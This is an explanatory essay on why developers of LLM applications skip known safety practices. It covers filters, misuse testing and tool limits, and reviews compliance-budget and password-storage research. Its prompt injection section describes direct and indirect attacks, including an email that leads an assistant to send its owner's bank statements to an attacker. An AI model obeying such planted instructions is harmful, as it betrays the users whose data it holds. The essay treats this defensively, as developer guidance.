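# The compliance budget and the knowledge-action gap: why developers of AI applications skip safety steps they know

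## What are developers who build on AI models asked to do to keep their products safe?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that reads and writes text. Most companies that offer a product built on an LLM rent access to the model over the internet from a model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, instead of training it themselves. Their programmers, called application developers, write the software around the model. The resulting product is an LLM application, and the company that offers it to users is the deployer.

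Model providers and security organisations publish plenty of advice on keeping products built on AI models from doing harm, but developers may know the advice without following it. The difference between the safe practices people know and those they carry out is called the knowledge-action gap. For example, a team may agree that somebody should try to misuse its chatbot before release, and then release it without trying. One explanation from computer security research is the compliance budget, the limited amount of effort a person will put into security rules before starting to skip them. Whether that explanation fits people who build on AI models depends partly on how much work the advice involves, which is easiest to see by following one message through one product.

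### One message through a shop's chatbot

An online shop might have a customer-service chatbot that can look up orders, cancel them and read emails from customers. A customer asks where order 123 is, and wants to cancel it if it has not left the warehouse.

The message first reaches the shop's own server, where the application code can check that the customer has logged in, refuse very long messages and run an input filter. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* includes a template for such a filter, in which a small model reads the message before the main model does and returns a true-or-false verdict on whether it is harmful. If the message passes, the code assembles a text for the main model from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the new message and descriptions of the tools the model may use. Microsoft advises developers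 to treat everything except the system prompt as untrusted, and never to put a customer's words into the system prompt.

The provider then runs the model on its computers and adds protections. Training makes the model refuse some requests. The service developers use to reach Google's Gemini models has built-in content filters, according to Google's *Safety guidance*, and OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by how risky they look.

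The model cannot cancel an order by itself. Instead of a reply, it may return a structured request that names the cancellation tool and the order number, and the shop's code either carries out the request or rejects it. The code can first check that order 123 belongs to the customer who is asking, and it can also wait for a person to approve the request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* uses nearly this case as its worked example. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval, the program pauses when the model tries to use it, and the order stays open until someone approves or rejects the request.

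The tool's result goes back to the model as more text, and the model writes its answer. The shop's code can then use an output filter to block or change that answer before the customer sees it. Apart from the provider's own protections, these checks exist only if the shop's developer has written them or switched them on. Google says "the onus is on developers" to use the models responsibly.

### Prompt injection

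Several of these checks exist because of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a message, web page or file as an instruction. Anthropic distinguishes direct injection, where the user is the attacker and types the manipulative text into the chat, from indirect injection, where the text is in something the model reads for an honest user. In an example from OpenAI's *Prompt injections*, an attacker's email tricks an assistant with access to someone's mailbox into finding the owner's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. The shop's chatbot also reads email, so anyone who can email the shop can try the same attack.

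Programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed database commands into web forms. They solved it with queries that send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database cannot confuse them. Language models have no equivalent. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing software for AI agents, explains that the system prompt, the customer's message, retrieved documents and tool results all reach the model in one stream, with no enforced boundary between them. Developers can still mark the boundary. Anthropic recommends delivering outside text only as a tool result, wrapped in a data format with clear delimiters, because it trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions that appear there. This makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

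OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, ranks prompt injection first among the ten main risks to LLM applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and to restrict what the model can then do. Respan reports that a community vote made up three quarters of the ranking's weight and a record of 6,639 classified incidents made up the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but it assumes that teams do the preventive work, and the count would be just as low if they were failing to notice successful attacks.

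### Five practices and the work in them

Filtering inputs and outputs is probably the quickest practice to start. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* begins with the Moderation API, a free classifier for unsafe content. But a general classifier will not flag a polite reply that promises a refund the shop does not give. The developer has to write a filter for that and decide what the customer sees when it flags a reply. Google suggests an error message, a scripted reply or a second attempt at the answer. Filters can also slow replies and block harmless text, as Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* notes about a tool that masks sensitive data.

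Developers can also put checks in the wrong place. Some LLM applications are agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and may hand work to other agents. In OpenAI's software kit for building them, an input check runs only on the first agent in a chain, and an output check runs only on the agent that produces the final answer. A developer who adds only these two checks leaves the steps in between unchecked, so OpenAI recommends putting further checks next to any tool that changes something.

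In misuse testing, developers try to make the application do harm so they can find and fix its weaknesses before release. This takes more time and imagination. OpenAI recommends testing a wide range of inputs, including both typical ones and attempts to break the product. Anthropic also recommends testing with documents, emails and tool results that contain planted injections. At the shop, someone has to invent cases such as a customer trying to get an ex-partner's address, or an email with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. They then have to run the cases, judge the replies, fix what failed and run everything again. Models can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so passing once is only weak evidence that the application is safe.

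Google describes the work involved in the most detail. It recommends setting minimum acceptable scores before testing begins. It also warns against relying too much on ready-made tests, since developers will probably have to build their own test sets with the help of human raters. It acknowledges that adversarial testing can take significant time from people who know the application well, and suggests using a second language model as the attacker to reduce that time.

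Limiting what the model's tools can do is the practice that still helps after an injection has got through. OWASP calls the underlying risk excessive agency, and moved it from sixth place to third in 2026. Usually, a tool can do more than its job requires. For example, a tool that only needs to read a mailbox can also send from it, or a lookup function connects to the database with an account that has permission to delete. The shop needs an account that can only read orders, a separate one for cancellations, and a rule about which actions need a human's approval. Microsoft suggests weighing whether an action is reversible and how much it affects. A developer can do most of this work once, but somebody has to answer the approval requests for as long as the chatbot runs.

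Developers are also asked to keep monitoring their products after release, with no end date. Anthropic advises them to analyse outputs regularly for signs of successful prompt injection, and to consider slowing down or banning users who keep probing for weaknesses. OpenAI recommends giving users an easy way to report problems and having a person read the reports. Google suggests thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and user studies if people use the product in unexpected ways.

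The remaining practice is to test again when the model changes. Developers tune their prompts and filters to the behaviour of one model, and a replacement may respond differently to the same attack. They sometimes have to switch because providers retire old models. Yet neither OpenAI's *Safety best practices* nor Anthropic's list of mitigations has a separate entry for this practice. Google recommends repeating the cycle of adjustment and testing before launch until the application performs well enough. The clearest request for renewed checks comes from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, but it is addressed to model providers. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* treats a significant update to a model as a reason to go through the relevant guidelines again.

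### How much advice there is

The number of separate actions depends on how one divides them, so the figures below follow the publishers' own headings and bullet points where these exist. The list includes the *Generative AI Profile* (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) because it is the most detailed of these documents and because Google refers developers to the NIST framework that the profile supplements.

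| Guidance | Main readers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Safety best practices* | Application developers | 10 headings |
| Anthropic, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* | Application developers | 14 steps: 4 against direct attacks, 8 against indirect ones, plus monitoring and combining safeguards |
| Google, *Safety guidance* | Application developers | 12 steps: a risk assessment, 8 example mitigations, 2 kinds of testing, and monitoring |
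| OWASP, Top 10 for LLM Applications | Developers and security teams | 10 risks, with mitigations for them |
| NIST, *Generative AI Profile* | Organisations that build or use generative AI | 12 risks, just over 200 suggested actions |
| Partnership on AI, deployment guidance | Model providers | No task list for application developers |

Adding these counts together would overstate the work. The lists overlap, a developer who uses one provider's model can ignore the other two providers' pages, and Google offers its eight mitigations as examples to consider. Not every NIST action applies to every organisation. But the individual counts can also understate the work, because one heading may cover several tasks. OpenAI's entry on constraining inputs and outputs covers limiting message length, limiting reply length, replacing free text with drop-down menus, and drawing answers from a checked set.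 The OWASP entry on excessive agency includes using fewer tools, narrower functions and tighter permissions.

The steps also vary widely in how long they take. Revoking a leaked access key takes minutes, while misuse testing can occupy several people for as long as the team chooses to continue. None of the three providers estimates how many hours any step takes. Google compares deciding what to tackle first to prioritizing bugs in a software project, and leaves that decision to the developer.

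Finding the advice takes work. OpenAI, for example, has separate pages for moderation, evaluation, agent safety, cybersecurity checks and users under 18, among others. The lists of risks also change. OWASP used the label LLM06 for excessive agency in its 2025 edition but uses it for runaway resource use in the 2026 edition, so a team that organised its tests by the old labels has to relabel them. OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in its first 48 hours, which suggests interest in the material, though not necessarily from developers. The download count is only weak evidence that people read the document, and it doesn't show whether anyone changed a product as a result.

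### What is binding

Very little of this advice is compulsory. Developers who use Gemini are contractually bound by Google's terms of service and prohibited use policy, but the steps in the *Safety guidance* are recommendations. Anthropic also has binding terms and a usage policy, and it presents its fourteen steps as ways to strengthen an application, particularly against uses that would violate those rules. Roughly speaking, the advice is about how to prevent the uses that the contracts prohibit.

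OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that applications send a safety identifier with each request. This is a scrambled code that lets OpenAI tell one end user from another. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes what happens when an organisation's requests repeatedly look dangerous. OpenAI first returns errors and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. If the application sends identifiers, OpenAI can instead block just the user responsible. A company that leaves them out therefore risks losing access because of its customers' conduct. The blocks on individual users currently concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, which a shop's chatbot will seldom see, so its developers risk little by leaving identifiers out.

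Developers' legal duties under the European Union's AI Act depend on whether they are "providers" or "deployers", which the Act defines differently from everyday usage. In everyday usage, the provider is the company that trained the model and the deployer is the business that builds a product on it, such as a shop with a chatbot. Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. OpenAI is therefore the provider of a model, while a shop that builds its own chatbot and runs it under its own brand is both the provider and the deployer of an AI system. If the shop instead licensed a finished chatbot that a software firm sells under the firm's name, the firm would be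 the provider and the shop only the deployer. A team that reads the Act with the everyday meanings in mind may look up the duties of deployers and miss its own duties as a provider.

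## What is a compliance budget, and how good is the evidence that people have one?

The idea of a compliance budget comes from research on office workers, who have to manage passwords, encrypt files and lock their screens alongside the work their employer judges them on. Researchers call this kind of security work a secondary task. Angela Sasse, a computer scientist at University College London, traces her interest in the problem to a study of password resets at the telecoms company BT (*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, slides from about 2012). Staff couldn't cope with the work the password policies created, so they got around the policies. As an example of how large the burden can get, Sasse cites half an hour a day spent logging in and two hours a month spent updating passwords.

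### The model

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits of complying, both for themselves and for the company. The decision depends on how large these seem to the employee. A tool that takes one minute but feels like five will put people off as if it took five.

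*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, 2016), a doctoral thesis that reviews the model, lists four ways a rule can burden an employee, not all of which involve lost time. It can slow down her main work. It can take away something useful, such as the ability to work from home. It can make a colleague trust her less, for example when she refuses to share a password. It can also make her look paranoid or like a poor team player.

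The compliance budget adds to ordinary cost-benefit reasoning the idea that burdens add up across rules and that people will bear only a limited total. Beautement and colleagues hold that people comply until they reach a threshold, after which compliance declines. The threshold also moves. *Human factors* (2009), a newspaper-style column, reports Sasse's point that the same burden weighs differently on different people and at different times. According to Kirlappos, a tight deadline reduces the effort an employee will put into complying.

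An organisation has five ways to influence whether employees comply. It can design security tools that take less effort, build a culture in which colleagues value security, explain the risks and how each employee's actions reduce them, monitor people more closely, or punish those it catches. Only better design reduces the effort of complying. The other four affect what an employee thinks she will gain by complying or lose by not complying. Kirlappos complains that organisations rely on monitoring and punishment and neglect the other three.

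### Three rules obeyed and a fourth skipped

The numbers in this example are invented. A clerk at an insurance company will put up with 30 minutes of security work a day. Her employer has four rules, which she encounters in the order shown.

| Rule | Effort as she perceives it | Running total | Loss it prevents, on average, per day | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in to each system separately | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | $4 | Obeys |
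| Lock the screen and put papers away | 5 minutes | 17 minutes | $1 | Obeys |
| Label every document by confidentiality | 10 minutes | 27 minutes | $2 | Obeys |
| Encrypt customer files before emailing them | 8 minutes | 35 minutes | $20 | Skips |

The clerk knows all four rules and doesn't object to encryption. But by the time she has a customer file to send, she has three minutes left, and encrypting it takes eight. The three rules she obeys together prevent $7 of losses a day, while the one she skips would have prevented $20.

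If she had planned her day using the fourth column, she would have encrypted the files and stopped following the rule that prevents the smallest loss, which is to lock her screen and put papers away. The other three rules take exactly 30 minutes and prevent $26 of losses a day. The example therefore assumes that she puts effort into rules as she meets them and cannot see how much each one is worth. Both assumptions are plausible for an office worker, because she has to sign in before she can start work, and the company and its customers lose the money if a file leaks.

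The company could fix this without asking her for more effort. A single sign-in that takes four minutes would bring the total to 27 minutes, and she would obey all four rules. Dropping the labels would bring it to 25. A training course on encryption might persuade her to skip a less valuable rule instead, but the course also takes time. Kirlappos points out that employees can use up their effort trying to understand security messages unrelated to their job. If a deadline cut her limit to 20 minutes, she would stop labelling documents as well.

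### What employees have told researchers

The largest body of evidence comes from one energy company. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) describes 126 interviews with the company's American and British staff. Its findings rest on a subset of these interviews, plus a full analysis of what interviewees said about access to files. Half of the employees shared passwords when a colleague needed access quickly, and 53% had put sensitive data on their own unencrypted USB drives because the company's encrypted ones were slower.

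The researchers sorted the reasons for breaking rules into three groups. Some employees could comply but thought it took too much effort, which is the reason the compliance budget describes. Others did not see the point, often because they misunderstood the risk. For instance, they thought that deleting the files from a USB drive made it safe, when anyone who finds the drive can often recover them. The rest could not comply because the encrypted drive was too small or the network drive was full. The paper does not give the share of cases in each group, so we can't tell how much of the rule-breaking happened because compliance took too much effort.

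The same team then surveyed 1,256 employees, using scenarios in which security conflicted with work. Each scenario offered four ways out. Respondents ranked these by how likely they were to use them and rated how serious a breach each one was. In one scenario, a group needs to share a large archive before a deadline, but some members lack permission to open it, and getting permission takes about a week. The most popular answer, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the restricted archive to the group's mailing list. The people who chose it rated its severity four out of five. In written comments, most respondents said that missing the deadline would definitely have severe consequences, while the security risk was only a possibility.

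This is good evidence of a knowledge-action gap, since people picked an option they themselves rated as a serious breach. It is weaker evidence of how often they would do so at work, because all four options broke the policy and nobody could choose to follow it. An even split would have given each option 25%, so 32.6% is a fairly modest lead.

The scenario may also have little to do with a budget. The employees face one rule that would delay them by a week, and they would probably break it even if it were the company's only security rule. To show that people have a budget, researchers would have to show that whether people follow a rule depends on how many *other* rules they are already following, and neither the interviews nor the survey measured that.

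Threats of punishment seem to have made little difference. In a footnote, Kirlappos and colleagues mention another company that publicly declared that breaking any of its main security rules was grounds for instant dismissal. By their account, enforcing this would have meant dismissing half its workforce every month.

### Shadow security

Some of the employees who broke a rule still tried to be secure. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews of about 50 minutes each and named this behaviour "shadow security". It occurs when employees who think they cannot follow the official rule create their own substitute, usually without the security department knowing.

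Thirty-seven participants had too many passwords to remember, so they wrote them down and took some step to protect the list. Twelve kept working copies of files on their laptops because the company's network connection was unreliable. One employee carried two laptops because neither let him do all his work. Another described a new colleague who waited about four months for his own system access and used other people's logins in the meantime. Team managers often decided what was acceptable, but the three managers in the study said nobody had trained them in security.

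All 118 participants understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it, so ignorance or indifference is a poor general explanation for their behavior. But they volunteered by answering a notice in the company newsletter, and people who care about security may be more likely to do that.

Shadow security is also evidence against a simple version of the budget. If employees skipped a rule because they had no effort left, we would not expect them to invent an alternative, especially one that takes more work, such as carrying two laptops instead of one. It seems more likely that people resist effort that interferes with their job but are still willing to make some effort for protections that fit around it. This is compatible with the 2008 model, which has always included perceived benefit, but it means that a budget measured in minutes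 leaves out a lot.

The shadow security paper explains that the paper from a year earlier grew out of a preliminary analysis of the same interviews, so the two are not independent evidence for the three reasons. The figures also depend heavily on how the researchers sorted the answers. The earlier paper says that half of employees shared passwords for quick access, whereas the later one mentions 13 people who described using a colleague's account because their own access was slow to arrive. These counts may cover somewhat different things, but they are far enough apart that I would not treat either as a reliable estimate of how common the practice was.

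### Herley's phishing calculation

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that people who ignore security advice are often making the right decision. He pointed out that everyone who follows a piece of advice spends effort on it, usually every day, while it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of people fall victim to an attack each year, that each victim suffers harm *H*, and that some advice lowers the fraction by Δ*p*. The advice is worth its cost to the average person only if

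cost of following it < Δ*p* × *H*.

Herley's complaint is that security experts check only whether Δ*p* is above zero. They treat the user's time as free.

His main example is the advice to read web addresses carefully in order to spot phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into typing their password. Herley uses an estimate that phishing catches 0.37% of users a year, and supposes that each victim spends ten hours sorting out the mess. The average user therefore loses

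0.0037 × 10 hours × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year.

Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. Even if it prevented all phishing, it would take 164 times as much time as it saved. To break even, a perfect defence could take no more than about 0.36 seconds a day, and one that halved the risk could take only half that.

Herley also makes the comparison in dollars. He values time at $14.50 an hour, twice the US minimum wage at the time, and assumes 180 million adults online, so an hour of everyone's time is worth $2.6 billion. A minute of checking per person per day comes to $15.9 billion a year, while victims' clean-up time comes to about $96 million. He estimates that phishers steal $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, which most banks refund. Adding the theft to the clean-up time gives $156 million, so following the advice costs about a hundred times as much as the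 attacks.

Several of these inputs are guesses, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion would hold even if they were far off. If each victim spent ten hours on clean-up, a minute of checking a day would save as much time as it took only if phishing caught about 61% of users every year. A stronger objection is that the victim rate is low partly because some people already check addresses, so attackers would catch more people if everyone took Herley's result as a reason to stop. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people, which banks won't refund. For example, an employee who gives away a work password can expose thousands of customers.

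Herley makes similar arguments about other rules. He could find no evidence that a browser's certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm. Regular password changes help only if a thief waits weeks before using a stolen password, and official guidance has since dropped that rule. Herley wants experts to withdraw outdated advice and rank the rest by importance, and he says explicitly that he is not encouraging people to ignore security altogether.

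Herley's argument and the compliance budget both explain why sensible people skip rules, but Herley's inequality is about whether a single rule is worth the effort, while the budget is about the total effort all the rules demand. The clerk's encryption rule easily passes Herley's test, since it takes eight minutes and prevents $20 of losses, but she skips it because the other rules have already used up her budget. If Herley's numbers are right, someone with a free afternoon and no other security rules would still have no good reason to spend a minute a day checking web addresses.

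The two explanations also make different predictions. If an employer removes an unrelated rule, the budget model predicts that people will start following some of the rules they had been skipping. Herley's inequality predicts no change, because removing one rule does not make another more valuable. Both explanations can be true, and Herley thinks they are. He notes that the US government's list of security tips for the public had 51 entries, each with at least a page of text. A person who has reached the limit of their effort can follow a new tip only by dropping an old one.

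### From intending to doing

Psychologists have long studied a closely related gap, between what people intend and what they do, mostly in health. Many people intend to exercise more and then do not. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) collected 47 experiments to find out how much intentions affect behavior. Each experiment randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, and Webb and Sheeran compared what those participants did with what the control group did.

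The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations on average, and changed behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour. Some of the change in behaviour may not have come from intentions. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports that Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments that did not change intentions significantly, and that behaviour still shifted by 0.20 standard deviations in those.

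Later reviews found a similar pattern. According to Conner and Norman, 25 experiments on diet and exercise raised intentions by 0.64 and changed behaviour by 0.41. In 11 experiments on exercise alone, the figures were 0.45 and 0.15. Conner and Norman also report that intentions predict behaviour less well when the goal is harder, and tend to do so when it conflicts with other goals, as it did in six of nine tests on exercise. Both findings fit the idea that security loses out to the main job.

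To close the knowledge-action gap, a person has to go from knowing about a practice to intending to do it, and then from intending to doing. Webb and Sheeran measured only the second step. They compared average shifts between groups rather than counting individuals, so their result doesn't mean that about half of all good intentions fail. It also doesn't show that effort is the obstacle, because people may fail to act when they forget or change their minds.

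*Mitigating the Security Intention-Behavior Gap* (Jenkins, Durcikova and Nunamaker, 2021) reports three experiments with students on how effort affects compliance. In the first, 80 students played new employees who had to write a financial report. They watched a video about strong passwords, received the company's password policy and passed a short test on it. One group then needed a single password for all the company's systems, while the other needed three different ones. The researchers scored each password from 0 to 5 against the policy, whose requirements included 15 characters and no dictionary words. The average score was 3.4 in the one-password group and 1.7 in the three-password group.

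Good intentions also predicted compliance less strongly when the work was harder. Each extra point on the intention scale was associated with 0.74 more points of compliance among students who made one password, but only 0.27 more among those who made three.

This is the best evidence here that effort itself makes people skip practices they know, since the researchers varied the effort and every student in the analysis had passed the test. It also comes closer to testing a budget than the interviews do, because students had to follow the same rule either once or three times. But three long passwords are also harder to remember than one, so memory may have been the limit. If the first of the three passwords was as good as the other group's single password, and the second and third were worse, that would suggest effort ran out, but the published averages combine all three.

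In the second experiment, 147 students ordered supplies from a website. Some logged in with only a password, while others also had to set up a device that generated a new code every minute. The students with the device chose weaker passwords, scoring 2.8 against 3.6 for the others. This closely fits the budget model, since one security task seems to have reduced the effort people put into another. But the students may instead have reasoned that a strong password mattered less because a thief would also need the device.

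The third experiment is harder to interpret. In it, 156 students evaluated printers for a client whose name they were supposed to keep secret, and a chatbot posing as a sales representative asked who the printer was for. The low-effort group saw a reminder of the policy just before the chat, and the others had to remember it. A student who gave the name away may have forgotten the rule.

### Can anyone measure the budget?

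The original study had 17 participants, which is enough to learn what kinds of reasons people give, but not to establish that effort adds up across rules or that there is a threshold. Most of the later interview evidence comes from the same university group and from a single company. The interviewees were also explaining their own rule-breaking, and it is more comfortable to tell a researcher that following a rule would have taken too long than to admit not caring about it.

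A bigger difficulty is that nobody has agreed on a unit. The burdens on Sasse's list include physical work, mental work, delay, having to restart a task, and risks to one's own productivity. Time in minutes is a measure of only some of these. When she made the slides, her group was still running laboratory studies with an adapted version of NASA's workload questionnaire, on which people rate how demanding a task feels. Such ratings could put different burdens on one scale, at least for one person on one day. It is much less clear that one person's score of 60 means the same as another's, or that two tasks rated 30 are as tiring as one rated 60.

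A compliance budget has no unit of measurement, so researchers have to infer its limit from what people have already done. If an employee follows nine rules and skips the tenth, they would conclude that her budget ran out after nine. If she follows the tenth as well, they would conclude that her budget was larger. Used this way, the model can't predict behaviour, because it fits any outcome.

In a proper test of the compliance budget, researchers would pick one rule, keep its benefit and the effort it takes fixed, and randomly give some employees more unrelated security work than others. If the model is right, the employees with more work will skip the rule more often. If there is a real threshold, compliance should also drop sharply at some level of load. A steady decline would suggest that people are making a gradual trade-off, and that "budget" is only a loose metaphor for it. The second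 experiment by Jenkins and colleagues is a partial version of this test, because it had only two levels of load and the rule's benefit may have changed.

### Willpower or time?

The word "budget" suggests a supply that people use up, as in a once-popular psychological theory of self-control. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that students who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolates gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who could eat the chocolates lasted about 19. The researchers proposed that self-control uses a limited resource, and called its exhaustion ego depletion. A 2010 review of nearly 200 tests estimated the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

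It then failed two large replications. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues ran the same experiment in 23 laboratories on more than 2,000 people and found an average effect of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues published a test by 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants, which found an effect of 0.06, also not significantly different from zero. Defenders of the theory reply that short laboratory tasks may be too mild to exhaust anyone. People do get tired after a long day, and these experiments don't contradict that, but they leave little reason to believe in a store of willpower that a few minutes of self-control can noticeably drain.

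I don't think the compliance budget needs such a store, so this doesn't seem a serious problem for it. An employee has a limited number of working hours, and every minute she spends on security is a minute less for the work her manager will judge. The first few minutes may come out of slack in her day and barely disrupt her other work. The next few push back a task that can wait, and after that she starts missing deadlines. Each additional minute therefore disrupts her work more than the last, and at some point even a useful rule is no longer worth following to her. This limits her total effort, and makes the limit depend on all the rules together, even if no mental resource runs out.

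The two versions predict different things. If people skip rules because they run out of willpower, they should follow fewer after any demanding task and more after a rest, however much time they have. If they skip rules because they run out of time, they should skip more just before a deadline and fewer when it is extended. The interviews and the survey fit the second pattern better. People emailed the restricted archive because getting permission would have taken a week, and waiting requires little self-control.

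Where time is the constraint, the employer largely decides the size of the compliance budget. A manager can enlarge it by setting aside hours for security work and accepting that other work will take longer. Extra time would not have helped much for the employees who wrote down their passwords, because they had run into the limits of memory.

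## Do professional programmers leave out security steps they know?

Researchers developed the idea of the compliance budget from interviews with office employees. Programmers might behave differently, because they know more about computers and protecting users' data is arguably part of their job. Their omissions also do more harm, since storing passwords badly endangers every account on a site, whereas an employee's weak password endangers only one.

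A website has to recognise a customer's password without keeping a readable copy of it. The standard method is to store only the output of a hash function, which turns the password into a string of characters that is very hard to reverse. When the customer next logs in, the site hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored string. A careful programmer also adds random characters, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that attackers cannot use a table of common passwords hashed in advance. If the programmer stores passwords as plain text instead, anyone who copies the database can read them all.

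Alena Naiakshina and her colleagues, most of them at the University of Bonn, have used this task to study students, freelancers and company developers.

### Students

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) asked 20 computer science students to write the code that registers new users on a social network for their university. The pages and the database code already existed, and the students could look up anything online. They received 100 euros for an eight-hour session, which included a survey and an interview.

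The researchers told half the students that the study was about password storage and asked them to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that it was about how easy Java frameworks are to use, and did not mention security. Within each half, five students used Spring, a framework with ready-made hashing functions, and five used JavaServer Faces, where they had to find or write the hashing code themselves.

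None of the ten students who had not received the request hashed the passwords. Seven of the ten who had received it did, but only four of those seven reached six points on the researchers' seven-point scale, which they counted as good industry practice.

Interviews afterwards showed that ignorance of hashing was not the main obstacle. Nine of the ten students who had received no request had at least a basic understanding of it, and six understood it in some depth. Two of those six could also explain salting and had finished in less than two and a half hours, so they had plenty of time. One student who had received the request couldn't explain hashing correctly but stored the passwords well, because Spring's functions did it for him.

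Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, enlarged the sample to 40 students. They kept 18 of the original 20, so this is a bigger version of the same experiment, not an independent check on it. Twelve of the 20 students with the request hashed the passwords, and again none of those without it did. The researchers also sorted the reasons for the 20 omissions:

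| Why the student did not store passwords securely | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not know that hashing and salting mattered here | 8 |
| Wrongly believed the passwords were already secure | 2 |
| Knew that security was needed, but gave no reason | 3 |
| Thought working features were more important | 3 |
| Said it was not part of the task | 2 |
| Tried and failed | 2 |

The first two rows describe missing knowledge, so at most half of these omissions are examples of the knowledge-action gap. The true share may be lower, because a student who had never thought of security might have been too embarrassed to say so. The table also shows that knowing about a security measure is different from recognising when it is needed. A student may be able to explain hashing to an interviewer and still not realise that the form she is building requires it.

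The role of effort is clearer among the students who *had* received the request. Six of these 20 never attempted secure storage, and all six blamed technical difficulties. One could not get the program to connect to the database and never got to the hashing. This is roughly what the budget model predicts, since the main task used up the effort available for the secondary one. One student in the 2017 study said "I'm lazy" when asked why he had stored the passwords in plain text despite the request.

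### Freelancers, pay and company developers

Of the 28 students who had not stored passwords securely, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested that claim in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up with a site for sharing sports photos. They hired freelancers to finish the registration code, saying they had just lost their developer. The sample was 43 people, but the results below exclude one who suspected a study.

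Of the 21 freelancers whose instructions did not mention security, 4 hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with 13 of the 21 who were asked for security. The freelancers were doing real work for a real client, and their results were much like the students', so it is harder to dismiss the earlier experiments as a product of the laboratory or of inexperience.

The researchers offered some freelancers 100 euros and others 200, but eventually paid everyone 200. Of the 20 offered 100 euros, 6 submitted code that hashed passwords, compared with 11 of the 22 offered 200. The difference is not statistically significant. However, with only about ten people in each combination of price and instructions, the study could have detected only a very large effect, so it does not show whether higher pay improves security.

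Pay had a clearer effect on whether freelancers took the job. When the offer asked for secure storage, 11 of 31 accepted at 100 euros and 14 of 20 at 200 euros. When it did not mention security, 12 of 18 accepted at 100 euros. The freelancers seem to have counted security as extra work when they decided whether the pay was enough. One who had submitted plain-text storage asked for another 20 euros to fix it.

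After the first submission, the researchers asked 18 freelancers who had stored the passwords in plain text to store them securely, and 12 then hashed them. The 18 took a median of a little over three hours to send a new version, but one added bcrypt, a recommended hash function, in four minutes. This freelancer, who told the researchers that he always writes the best code, had first left out a step that he could do almost at once.

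The other six did not know enough. Three used Base64, a way of rewriting text in different characters that anyone can reverse. Three encrypted the passwords with a key, so a thief who finds the key can read them all. Several of the twelve who did hash used MD5, which is so fast to compute that attackers can try a huge number of guesses.

Naiakshina (2020), in *Don't Blame Developers!*, compared the students and freelancers with programmers employed by companies. Asking for security helped the company programmers too. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, review the whole series and report that asking for security multiplied the odds of secure storage by up to 30, a far larger effect than the choice of framework. The probability of secure storage rises by less than the odds do. If a programmer had a 10% chance of storing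 passwords securely, multiplying the odds by 30 would raise that chance to about 77%.

In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) later repeated the task with 80 freelance programmers who had AI assistants. They hired the freelancers in 2024 and told them it was research, because an earlier replication had found that programmers stored passwords no differently when they believed the work was for a real company. The table counts everyone whose first submission hashed the passwords, even if the hashing was weak.

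| Study | Participants | Hashed without a request | Hashed with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naiakshina and colleagues, 2017 | Students | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Naiakshina and colleagues, 2018 | Students, 18 of them from 2017 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Naiakshina and colleagues, 2019 | Freelancers | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Yardim and colleagues, 2026 | Freelancers with access to AI assistants | 6 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

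### What a request changes

A request to store passwords securely adds work without explaining how to do it. In the 2017 experiment, the students who received the request took about 25 minutes longer on average, though the times varied so much that the true difference could be larger or zero. If programmers left out hashing mainly because they had no effort to spare, the request alone should not have helped much. It helped a great deal, so most of those who responded to it must have had effort to spare that they were using on other things or not using.

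This is consistent with the compliance budget, because a programmer gains more by complying when the client has asked for security and will judge the job partly on it. But it means that a low limit on effort is a poor explanation for most of the plain-text passwords in these experiments.

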